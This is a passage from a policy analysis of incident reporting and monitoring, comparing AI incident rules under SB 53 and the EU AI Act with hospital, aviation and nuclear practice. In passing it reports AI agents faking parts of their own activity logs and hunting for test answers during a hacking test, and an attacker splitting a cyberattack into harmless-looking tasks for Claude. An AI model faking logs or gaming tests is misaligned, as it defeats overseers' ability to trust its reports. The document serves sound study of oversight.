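### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these rules because it was serious but injured nobody. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local.

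The definitions largely explain this. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach caused none of these. It is less clear whether the fourth applies. In late August METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exemption for tests might not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not trying to elicit deception. Whether the incident qualified would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is hard to argue that agents looking for test answers came close to killing 50 people, but some experts might see the coordination and the faked logs as the kind of warning sign that the fourth category should catch. Snow gave his view before METR published its findings.

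GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. The most likely reason is the European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which requires neither an injury nor a catastrophic risk. However, OpenAI may have notified them as a precaution, so the notification does not prove that it was legally required. The voluntary federal practices came too late to apply to the breach, but it would clearly have counted as a control incident under them.

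The developer is usually the first to decide which rules apply. OpenAI's framework describes an internal plan that defines safety incidents broadly. Under the plan, staff investigate each case and then determine whether the law requires a report. A regulator may therefore never hear about a borderline case unless someone outside the company discovers it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but now supports strengthening SB 53.

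### Counting repeated failures

The visa applications show how hard it is to count repeated failures. Anthropic's model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The applications could count as one incident because the behaviour was the same, two because it happened in separate periods, or 20 because the State Department received 20 forms. Sidhu and colleagues raise the same question about harms spread across many deployments of one model.

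Public totals of AI incidents vary. In a TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga refers to roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, but his own tally is over 80. NIST slides list about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, and adding up their entries would count many events twice. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry, so it can't provide reliable totals by type of failure.

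Some harms also consist of many events that look harmless individually. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes an incident in one occurrence. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to each other, without explicit coordination, and a state-linked group that carried out a cyberattack by dividing it into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude. No single task would clearly have required a report. A provider is more likely to detect such patterns through the continuous measurement in Article 72 than by waiting for one event serious enough to report under Article 73.

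### What 480 public incidents can show

Mumtaz and colleagues examined whether monitoring and reporting are visible when AI systems fail. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

Software then searched the reports and data on each incident for signs of compliance with the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIST's voluntary risk management framework. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. Mumtaz and colleagues have not yet compared the results with experts' judgements of the same cases.

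One study of AI incidents found evidence of continuous monitoring, as NIST's framework describes it, in 9.4% of them. Among incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, 82.9% had no evidence of a formal report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of all incidents, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

These percentages depend heavily on what journalists chose to write. A news story about a chatbot's dangerous advice rarely mentions whether the company samples its logs, and a company can report to a regulator without telling the press. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a lack of public information rather than a failure to act.

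The database also tends to omit failures that companies' monitors caught. Outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators detected 95% of the 480 incidents, but monitors could still be catching most failures. Suppose that 1,000 failures occur and monitors catch 900 of them. The companies fix nearly all of these quietly, and only 5 become public. If outsiders discover 95 of the remaining 100, the database will contain 100 incidents, and outsiders will have detected 95% of them even though monitors caught 90% of all failures.

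Mumtaz and colleagues rely most on a comparison between incidents that companies detected themselves and all others. They rated 87.5% of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the other 456. They warn that the sample is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. More fundamentally, the comparison is partly circular, because their test for Article 72 compliance used the method of detection as an input and so counted internal detection as evidence of monitoring.

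It is also misleading to call these incidents violations of the AI Act, because a company could not breach a 2024 law in 2021, and Articles 72 and 73 still did not apply to high-risk systems when the sample ended. NIST's framework is voluntary, so departing from it is not a legal violation. The GDPR did apply throughout, but Mumtaz and colleagues found too little evidence to classify 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents. Their study is good evidence that the public can rarely tell whether a company was monitoring its system, but it provides little evidence of how many companies were.

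### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
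5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection for what they report.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face breach supports several of these. It began in an internal test, and METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed to it. The investigation covered 18 days, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Preserving data matters because the same agent may behave differently on a second run. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop identified this as an obstacle to reproducing incidents.

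The main argument for reporting near misses is that regulators should be able to learn from failures before anyone dies. Under SB 53, an AI agent's break-in to a hospital's network may never be reported if it hurts nobody, even though the next break-in could exploit the same weakness. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident and lists uses for the reports, such as preventing recurrences, discovering new risks and testing whether safeguards work. Airlines have collected near-miss reports for decades for similar reasons.

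The main objection is that a wider reporting duty would overwhelm regulators. The California office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable because AI companies and security researchers are already looking into tens of thousands of problematic steps by models. A regulator that received 50,000 reports a year would need about 14 full-time staff to spend half an hour on each, or more than 400 to spend two working days investigating each.

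This is a reason not to require a full report for every near miss, but developers could still write full reports on those that might have caused severe harm and submit monthly counts of the rest, along with how much the system was used. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which would also let people outside the companies report what they see. The right threshold is hard to know in advance, so it makes sense to follow *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advises policymakers to build in ways of changing thresholds and the metrics behind them.

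Getting honest reports may be harder than handling the volume of reports. As Hoefer points out, a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. A safe harbour makes reporting less risky, but if it is too generous, a negligent company could gain protection by reporting first. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot therefore seems wiser than immediate blanket protection.

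### Violation rates in law

None of the AI incident rules compared here requires developers to report a violation rate or sets a limit on one. The numbers in these rules refer to the size of a harm or the deadline for a report. Article 72 comes closest, since a provider could calculate a rate from the performance data it collects.

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, goes further by requiring online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use to moderate content. It sets no maximum error rate either.

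A legal limit on detected violations could reward poor monitoring. Suppose the law allowed one detected violation per 10,000 sessions, and two developers each had a true rate of 2 per 10,000. A developer whose monitor caught 40% of violations (a recall of 40%) would record 0.8 per 10,000 and pass. A developer with a recall of 60% would record 1.2 and fail, even though its system was no worse and its monitoring was better. To make a limit workable, regulators would have to require developers to report coverage and recall alongside the rate, and ask an independent evaluator to check the recall by planting known violations.

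## Hospitals: what voluntary reports miss and what too many alarms do

Hospitals collect reports of harm from staff and monitor many patients continuously. Researchers have checked both methods against patients' records, so hospitals offer unusually good evidence about how each one fails. Staff report only a small share of the harm patients suffer. Bedside monitors sound so often that staff respond late to some alarms and ignore others.

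### Counting harm from patients' records

Doctors call harm from medical care an adverse event. It need not involve a mistake, so an allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug can count. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an independent US organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool to count adverse events across a whole hospital. Despite its name, the tool is a procedure that people follow:

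1. The hospital draws a random sample of records from patients whose stay has ended.
2. Two or three reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search each record for triggers. These are clues to possible harm, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further and judge whether care harmed the patient, and how badly.
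4. A doctor examines their findings and signs off on them.

The list contains 47 to 55 triggers, according to *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool*. A trigger doesn't prove harm. If a patient received an opioid antidote, the notes might show that a nurse had given too large a dose of the opioid and the patient had nearly stopped breathing, or that a doctor had given the antidote as a precaution.

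Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this procedure with two cheaper methods: the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems and the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of government measures that software calculates from the codes hospitals assign when patients leave. They used 795 records of adults admitted in October 2004 to three large US hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes.

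| Method | Adverse events found | Events in the three most severe of five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger review | 354 | 26 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 393 | 33 |

About a third of admissions involved at least one adverse event. Staff had reported 1% of the events. They had reported 2 of the 33 most severe ones, which is a slightly higher rate, but with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

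Trigger review was not perfect either. Eight of the events ended in death, and the table lists only four of those under trigger review and the other four under the Patient Safety Indicators. The three methods' counts add up to the total, which suggests that trigger review also missed all four events that staff reported.

The 1% figure warrants caution because it comes from three hospitals more than 20 years ago, and all of the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the tool and partly funded the study. But later research also found that voluntary reports miss most events. A study of a large Texas health system, summarised by AHRQ PSNet (2014), a US government patient-safety site, concluded that voluntary reports or Patient Safety Indicators would have revealed less than 5% of the events that trigger review found. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using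 Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that found a share of about 4% for voluntary reports. The share probably varies between hospitals, but it seems to be consistently very small.

### Why staff don't report

The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded 266 harm events that its own reviewers had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered the inspector general's survey in 2023. The hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events, and the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%.

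Those hospitals recorded about 35% of events, far more than the 1% to 5% in the studies of voluntary reports, because the inspector general counted events captured by any of a hospital's surveillance systems. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication, notes that hospitals most often found the recorded events by reviewing medical records by hand. The higher figure is therefore partly evidence that record review finds events, and it doesn't show that staff have become much better at reporting them.

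Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. In other cases, they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's illness (20%), recording such events was not standard practice (18%), or they thought the hospital's systems should have flagged the event (8%). Neither publication lists fear of blame as a reason, although a hospital answering a government inspector might be reluctant to mention it.

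HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) attributes many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm and recommends that federal agencies agree on common ones. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki for a similar reason. Encouraging people to report incidents does little good if they don't think they have seen anything worth reporting.

Mandatory reporting did not fill the gap. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 harm events they had recorded to outside authorities, and they reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Those reports covered about 2% of the original 266 events, partly because the rules were narrow and partly because hospitals didn't follow them. AI laws that rely on developers to find and classify their own incidents could easily have both problems.

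### What reports still offer

Record review is also limited, because people can read only a small sample. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records every month for four years. If a third of patients suffer an adverse event, the margin of error on 20 records is about 21 percentage points either way. A full year of 240 records reduces it to about 6 points. That is precise enough to detect a large change from one year to the next, but a single month's figure is too imprecise to be of much use.

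A small sample of records is unlikely to include rare events. If a surgical error occurs in 1 of every 10,000 admissions, reviewers who read 240 records a year would come across it about once every 42 years, while a nurse who sees the error can report it the same day.

A report can also explain what a record leaves out. The record may show that a patient received the wrong drug, while the nurse knows that the pharmacy had begun stocking two drugs in nearly identical vials. If she notices the mix-up before giving the injection, the record may not mention it, and the hospital will probably learn of the near miss only if she reports it.

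The number of reports is still not a good measure of safety. In the study by Classen and colleagues, staff at one hospital had reported none of the 161 adverse events that trigger review found in the same sample. Anyone comparing the three hospitals by their reports would have thought this one the safest. Reports also help only if someone acts on them, and HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer.

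Rates from record review are also hard to compare between hospitals, because reviewers have to use their judgement. The Estonian study cites an average agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues note that reported rates vary widely (*Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, 2022). Record review is safer for following one hospital over time, with the same reviewers and definitions, than for ranking hospitals.

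### Alarms that staff stop hearing

Continuous monitoring does not depend on anyone deciding to write a report, but someone still has to respond to the alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days and counted more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

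Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Some monitors had unsuitable settings, while others misread the heart signals of patients with pacemakers. A patient brushing their teeth can also set off a false alarm for a life-threatening rhythm.

Many of the true alarms needed no response either. The nurses confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, but 93% of the episodes were too short to warrant treatment, leaving about 12 that needed it. High precision alone would therefore not have solved the problem. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms call for any action.

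In a case that became public in 2010, a monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Swedish study *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how response times change with the number of alarms. It covered 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those caused by a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed the most severe clinical alarms within 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds.

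When alarms became more frequent, responses to the less severe ones slowed the most. By the study's estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than 1 second to the typical response time for a severe alarm and about 21 seconds for a less severe one. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the worst emergencies by letting other alarms wait, which is sensible as long as the monitor has ranked the alarms correctly.

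Fatigue may not have caused the delay, though. Busy hours bring more alarms and also more of all other work. Less severe alarms also stopped on their own if the patient's readings returned to normal, so staff had less reason to hurry. The researchers could not determine which alarms were false or whether the delays harmed anyone.

Their interviews also revealed that nobody had clear responsibility for the alarms. Almost everyone said the whole team shared it, and one doctor described colleagues leaving an alarm to sound because each assumed it was someone else's problem. An organisation can clarify who is responsible without changing any alarm thresholds.

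### Changing thresholds and delays

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms by adjusting thresholds to individual patients or by preparing the skin better so that electrodes don't come loose. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such measures reduced heart-related alarms by between 9% and 50%. These figures don't show whether patients were better off. With fewer alarms, staff might respond faster to the rest or miss more emergencies, and only a comparison of patient outcomes before and after the change could show which.

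Another option is to delay the alarm, so that it sounds only if a reading stays abnormal for a set time. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborn babies, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented roughly 490,000 of them, but every remaining alarm would have come 30 seconds later, including those for babies who urgently needed help. A simple delay would also hide a series of brief drops in oxygen, which might itself be a warning sign.

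### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so a reliable warning would be valuable. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

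Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments, reports that in the earlier test the model flagged 33% of the inpatients who had sepsis, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, the model flagged about 840 of the Michigan cases and missed about 1,700, and staff would have had to review about eight patients for each true case.

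Those figures imply alerts for about 7,000 stays, which fits the "nearly a fifth" of patients that MedCity News (2021) reported. Wong told the publication that the alerts were frequent but had minimal benefit beyond what clinicians already did. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful.

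Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5. The disagreement was partly about what the model should predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

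Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Two other evaluations followed within months, one by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* and the other by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

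| Test of version 2 | Recall | Precision | Patients reviewed per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 60%, fixed in advance | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Massachusetts | 82% | 11% | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston area | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

Version 2 is clearly better than the old version, which had a precision of 7% to 14% in the four health systems at the same 60% recall. But most of version 2's alerts are still false, and the tests show several ways its headline figures can be misleading.

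One hospital system had to set the sepsis model's alert threshold at a score of 14 to reach 60% recall, and another had to set it at 37. A threshold copied from one to the other could have missed many more cases or produced far more false alerts. The model could not give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood test, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. The share of sepsis cases this removed varied between hospitals and was 30% in Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%.

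The definition of sepsis matters just as much. Dutta and colleagues applied three accepted definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases, depending on the definition. Any AI developer that counts violations of a vaguely worded rule should expect the total to vary similarly with how the rule is interpreted.

The results also depend on whether one counts patients or alerts. A patient may receive hundreds of scores during a stay. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each patient once, using the highest score, and found about 6 false alerts for every true one. They then judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This method, which is closer to what staff experience, raised the ratio to 24 to 1 and lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62.

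Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell again, to 0.53, hardly better than chance. A false alert at 2 a.m. would mute alerts about that patient until 10 a.m., even if the patient began to deteriorate at 8 a.m. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, so muting is particularly likely to hide the later, correct ones. A developer that mutes repeated alerts about one user or agent could miss an escalation in the same way.

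### What carries over to AI monitoring

AI developers could easily copy the Global Trigger Tool. They would sample sessions at random, search them for clues such as a deleted file or an angry reply, and have reviewers judge any session that contained a clue. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also had two stages, but it aimed to find rare break-ins, not to estimate a rate.

AI developers' logs can capture every action, whereas a nurse may forget to write something down. But a hospital record often includes the harm itself, while a chatbot's log ends when the user stops typing. If the user follows dangerous medical advice from the chatbot the next morning, the log may not show any resulting harm. Log review is therefore better at measuring violations than harm.

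A monitor only as accurate as the sepsis alert would have far lower precision on AI violations, because violations are much rarer than sepsis. At the health system with the lowest false-alarm rate of the four, the sepsis model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis. If 1 in 100,000 AI sessions contained a violation, a monitor with that false-alarm rate and 60% recall would be right in only about 1 of every 6,700 alerts. AI monitors need far lower false-alarm rates than hospitals have achieved, or a second stage that discards most false alerts before a person sees them.

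Some of the hospital findings depend on conditions at the bedside. Nurses hear alarms while they are treating other patients, and they may have seconds to respond. Someone who reviews flagged transcripts can sort them by severity and leave the minor ones for later, so the Swedish response times are a poor guide to how quickly that person would work. Reviewers would probably still come to distrust a system that is usually wrong, since that distrust doesn't depend on noise. But how much they would distrust it is hard to predict, because even in hospitals, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue or agreed on how to measure it.

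If the sepsis alert misses a patient, nurses and doctors still see that patient and often recognise the illness themselves. But an AI agent working overnight may have nobody else watching it, so a monitor with the same recall would leave more failures undiscovered.

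## Airlines and nuclear plants: small deviations as early warning

Airlines have partly solved the problem that hospitals still struggle with. Crews file many safety reports, and recorders measure what happened on flights that nobody reported. US nuclear regulators go further by setting a fixed response for each level of certain measurements. Both industries act on small deviations hoping to prevent disasters, but researchers disagree about how well the deviations predict them.

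### Reports that crews can safely file

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

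The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA had promised to waive discipline in most cases, but the NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes misgivings about giving sensitive information to an agency that could also punish people. The pilots' union wanted NASA to receive the reports instead, because NASA had no enforcement powers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on that basis in April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA funding it.

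Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can all report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the person's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes an alert after which Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for pavement in use.

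Reporting does not erase a violation. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

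The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. The FAA's *Business Rules* explain that NASA passes reports about crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports about accidents to the investigators.

These terms protect individuals who make honest mistakes, whereas the safe harbours that GovAI suggests for AI incidents would protect companies. An engineer who left a test sandbox connected to the internet may worry more about their employer's reaction than a regulator's, so protecting only the company might not produce many candid reports.

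### Why NASA's reports cannot give rates

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually receives over 10,000 a month, up from about 400 a month at the start, but these reports can't show how often anything happens. FAA guidance advises against using them to determine trends or distributions in general, because many people never report and motivation to report varies between professions. When NASA published a set of 50 drone reports, it similarly warned that it is hard to infer how common a problem is from voluntary reports, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*.

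The number of reports can change even if people are no more or less likely to make mistakes. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers' share of reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, after a new reporting programme for controllers began sending copies to NASA.

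Individual reports can also be inaccurate. NASA does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Protection from punishment can also skew which reports are filed, because some people may file mainly to reduce their own culpability.

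Voluntary reports can at least establish a minimum number of incidents. Between 1988 and 1994, pilots and others reported 34,404 cases in which an aircraft overshot its assigned altitude. The true number was probably much higher, but the reports were enough to show that overshoots were a widespread problem. A minimum may be all a regulator needs to decide whether to investigate a hazard, but the regulator can't use it to tell whether a remedy worked.

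NASA tried to measure how often events actually occurred by telephoning a random sample of airline pilots. Interviewers asked how much the pilots had flown and how often they had experienced each event on a list in the previous 60 days. The project completed 26,170 interviews, and 81% of the eligible pilots it contacted took part. It collected enough data to measure trends over three years for 43 of the 91 questions with numerical answers. The rates of 14 events fell, 2 rose and 27 showed no significant change. The other 48 events were too rare to analyse.

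The National Academies criticised the survey because it sampled too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones. NASA's team found that the selection rules did not affect the trend for most questions. Both can be right, since a sample with too many wide-body pilots would distort the overall rate of an event but could still show whether the rate was rising, provided the bias stayed constant. AI developers could similarly survey a random sample of users to learn about harms that never appear in their logs.

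### What flight recorders add

Most large airlines now also collect recorder data from routine flights, a practice called flight data monitoring, or Flight Operational Quality Assurance in the United States. After a flight, software compares recorded values such as speed, descent rate and flap position with limits the airline has chosen. When a value crosses its limit, the software logs an event and grades it by how far or how long the aircraft exceeded the limit. Analysts then track events per 1,000 flights. US rules bar the FAA from using the data to punish anyone except for criminal or deliberate acts.

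Unstable approaches are a good example. Under the Flight Safety Foundation's widely used criteria, an aircraft must be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. To be stable, it must be on the correct path with its wheels and flaps set for landing, flying no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed and descending no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. Otherwise, the crew should abandon the landing and go around for another attempt.

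Suppose an airline grades a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute at this point as a minor event, above 1,200 as moderate and above 1,500 as severe. A flight descending at 1,300 feet per minute counts as a moderate event even if it lands smoothly and the pilots see nothing wrong. In a quarter with 50,000 approaches, the airline records 1,500 unstable ones, or 30 per 1,000. On one runway, 72 of 900 approaches are unstable, or 80 per 1,000. At the airline's average rate, that runway would have had about 27, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

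The recorders show that aircraft reach this runway too high and then descend steeply, but not why. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) notes that such data do not reveal the pilots' intentions. The airline learns from its crews' reports that controllers routinely keep arriving aircraft high to separate them from other traffic. It asks for a different arrival route and checks the next quarter's recordings to see whether the change helped. Airlines can collect these reports through their own protected programmes. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators.

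Grading also reveals changes that the total hides. If the airline still has 30 unstable approaches per 1,000 but severe events rise from 1 per 1,000 to 3, it now has 150 severe events a quarter instead of 50.

Flight recorders also miss some problems. The software that checks their data finds only deviations for which someone has set a limit, so it might not flag a crew that misunderstands a clearance but flies smoothly. Many small private aircraft have no suitable recorder, just as developers have no logs from open-weight models that customers run themselves.

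Crews can also ignore a rule even when airlines measure compliance with it. The Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in about 97% of those cases, despite being instructed to go around. Nearly all of these landings end safely, so pilots come to see the rule as fussy and ignore it.

### How a reactor turns from green to red

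The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Plants report performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC gives each one a colour. Its inspectors also assign colours to problems they find.

One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns, known as scrams, while a reactor is critical, which means that it is sustaining a nuclear chain reaction. Automatic and manual shutdowns both count. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives the formula in its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline*:

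rate = unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the last four quarters

A reactor that runs for 80% of a year accumulates about 7,000 critical hours. A plant with three unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 critical hours has a rate of 2.6 per 7,000 hours and is green, while a plant with three in 5,000 hours has a rate of 4.2 and is white. Plants with fewer than 2,400 critical hours don't calculate a rate, because a single shutdown would affect it too much.

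| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours | The NRC's response if nothing else is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Routine inspections, while the company corrects minor problems itself |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | An extra inspection to check that the company has found and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | A broader inspection that also looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
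| Red | More than 25 | An extensive inspection of the whole plant, with senior NRC managers involved and formal orders possible |

The colours work like a failure budget with several levels. The company knows in advance how many shutdowns it can have before the NRC steps in, and the NRC does not have to argue each time about whether to act. The NRC responds more strongly to several white or yellow results together than to any one of them alone. No colour on this indicator shuts a plant down automatically, but the NRC can order a shutdown if it judges performance unacceptable.

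The NRC set the thresholds in two ways, described in its staff's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999). For the boundary between green and white, it used the industry's record in the mid-1990s to choose a value that about 95% of plants would meet. A white rating therefore means that a plant is unusual, not necessarily dangerous. For the higher boundaries, it used models of how a shutdown could lead to reactor core damage. Yellow begins roughly where the extra shutdowns would raise the estimated chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per year, and red where they would raise it by 1 in 10,000 per year.

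A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise the oversight process, so anyone relying on these values should check the agency's current guidance.

An AI developer could copy the first method fairly easily by comparing a new model's violation rate with those of earlier models. The second method needs a model of how minor violations lead to a disaster, with a probability for each step. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building such models for machines whose parts they understand. Nobody has anything comparable for AI agents, so a developer that set a "red" threshold today would have to rely mostly on judgement.

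### Texas City and the wrong indicator

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raised the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of the victims were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

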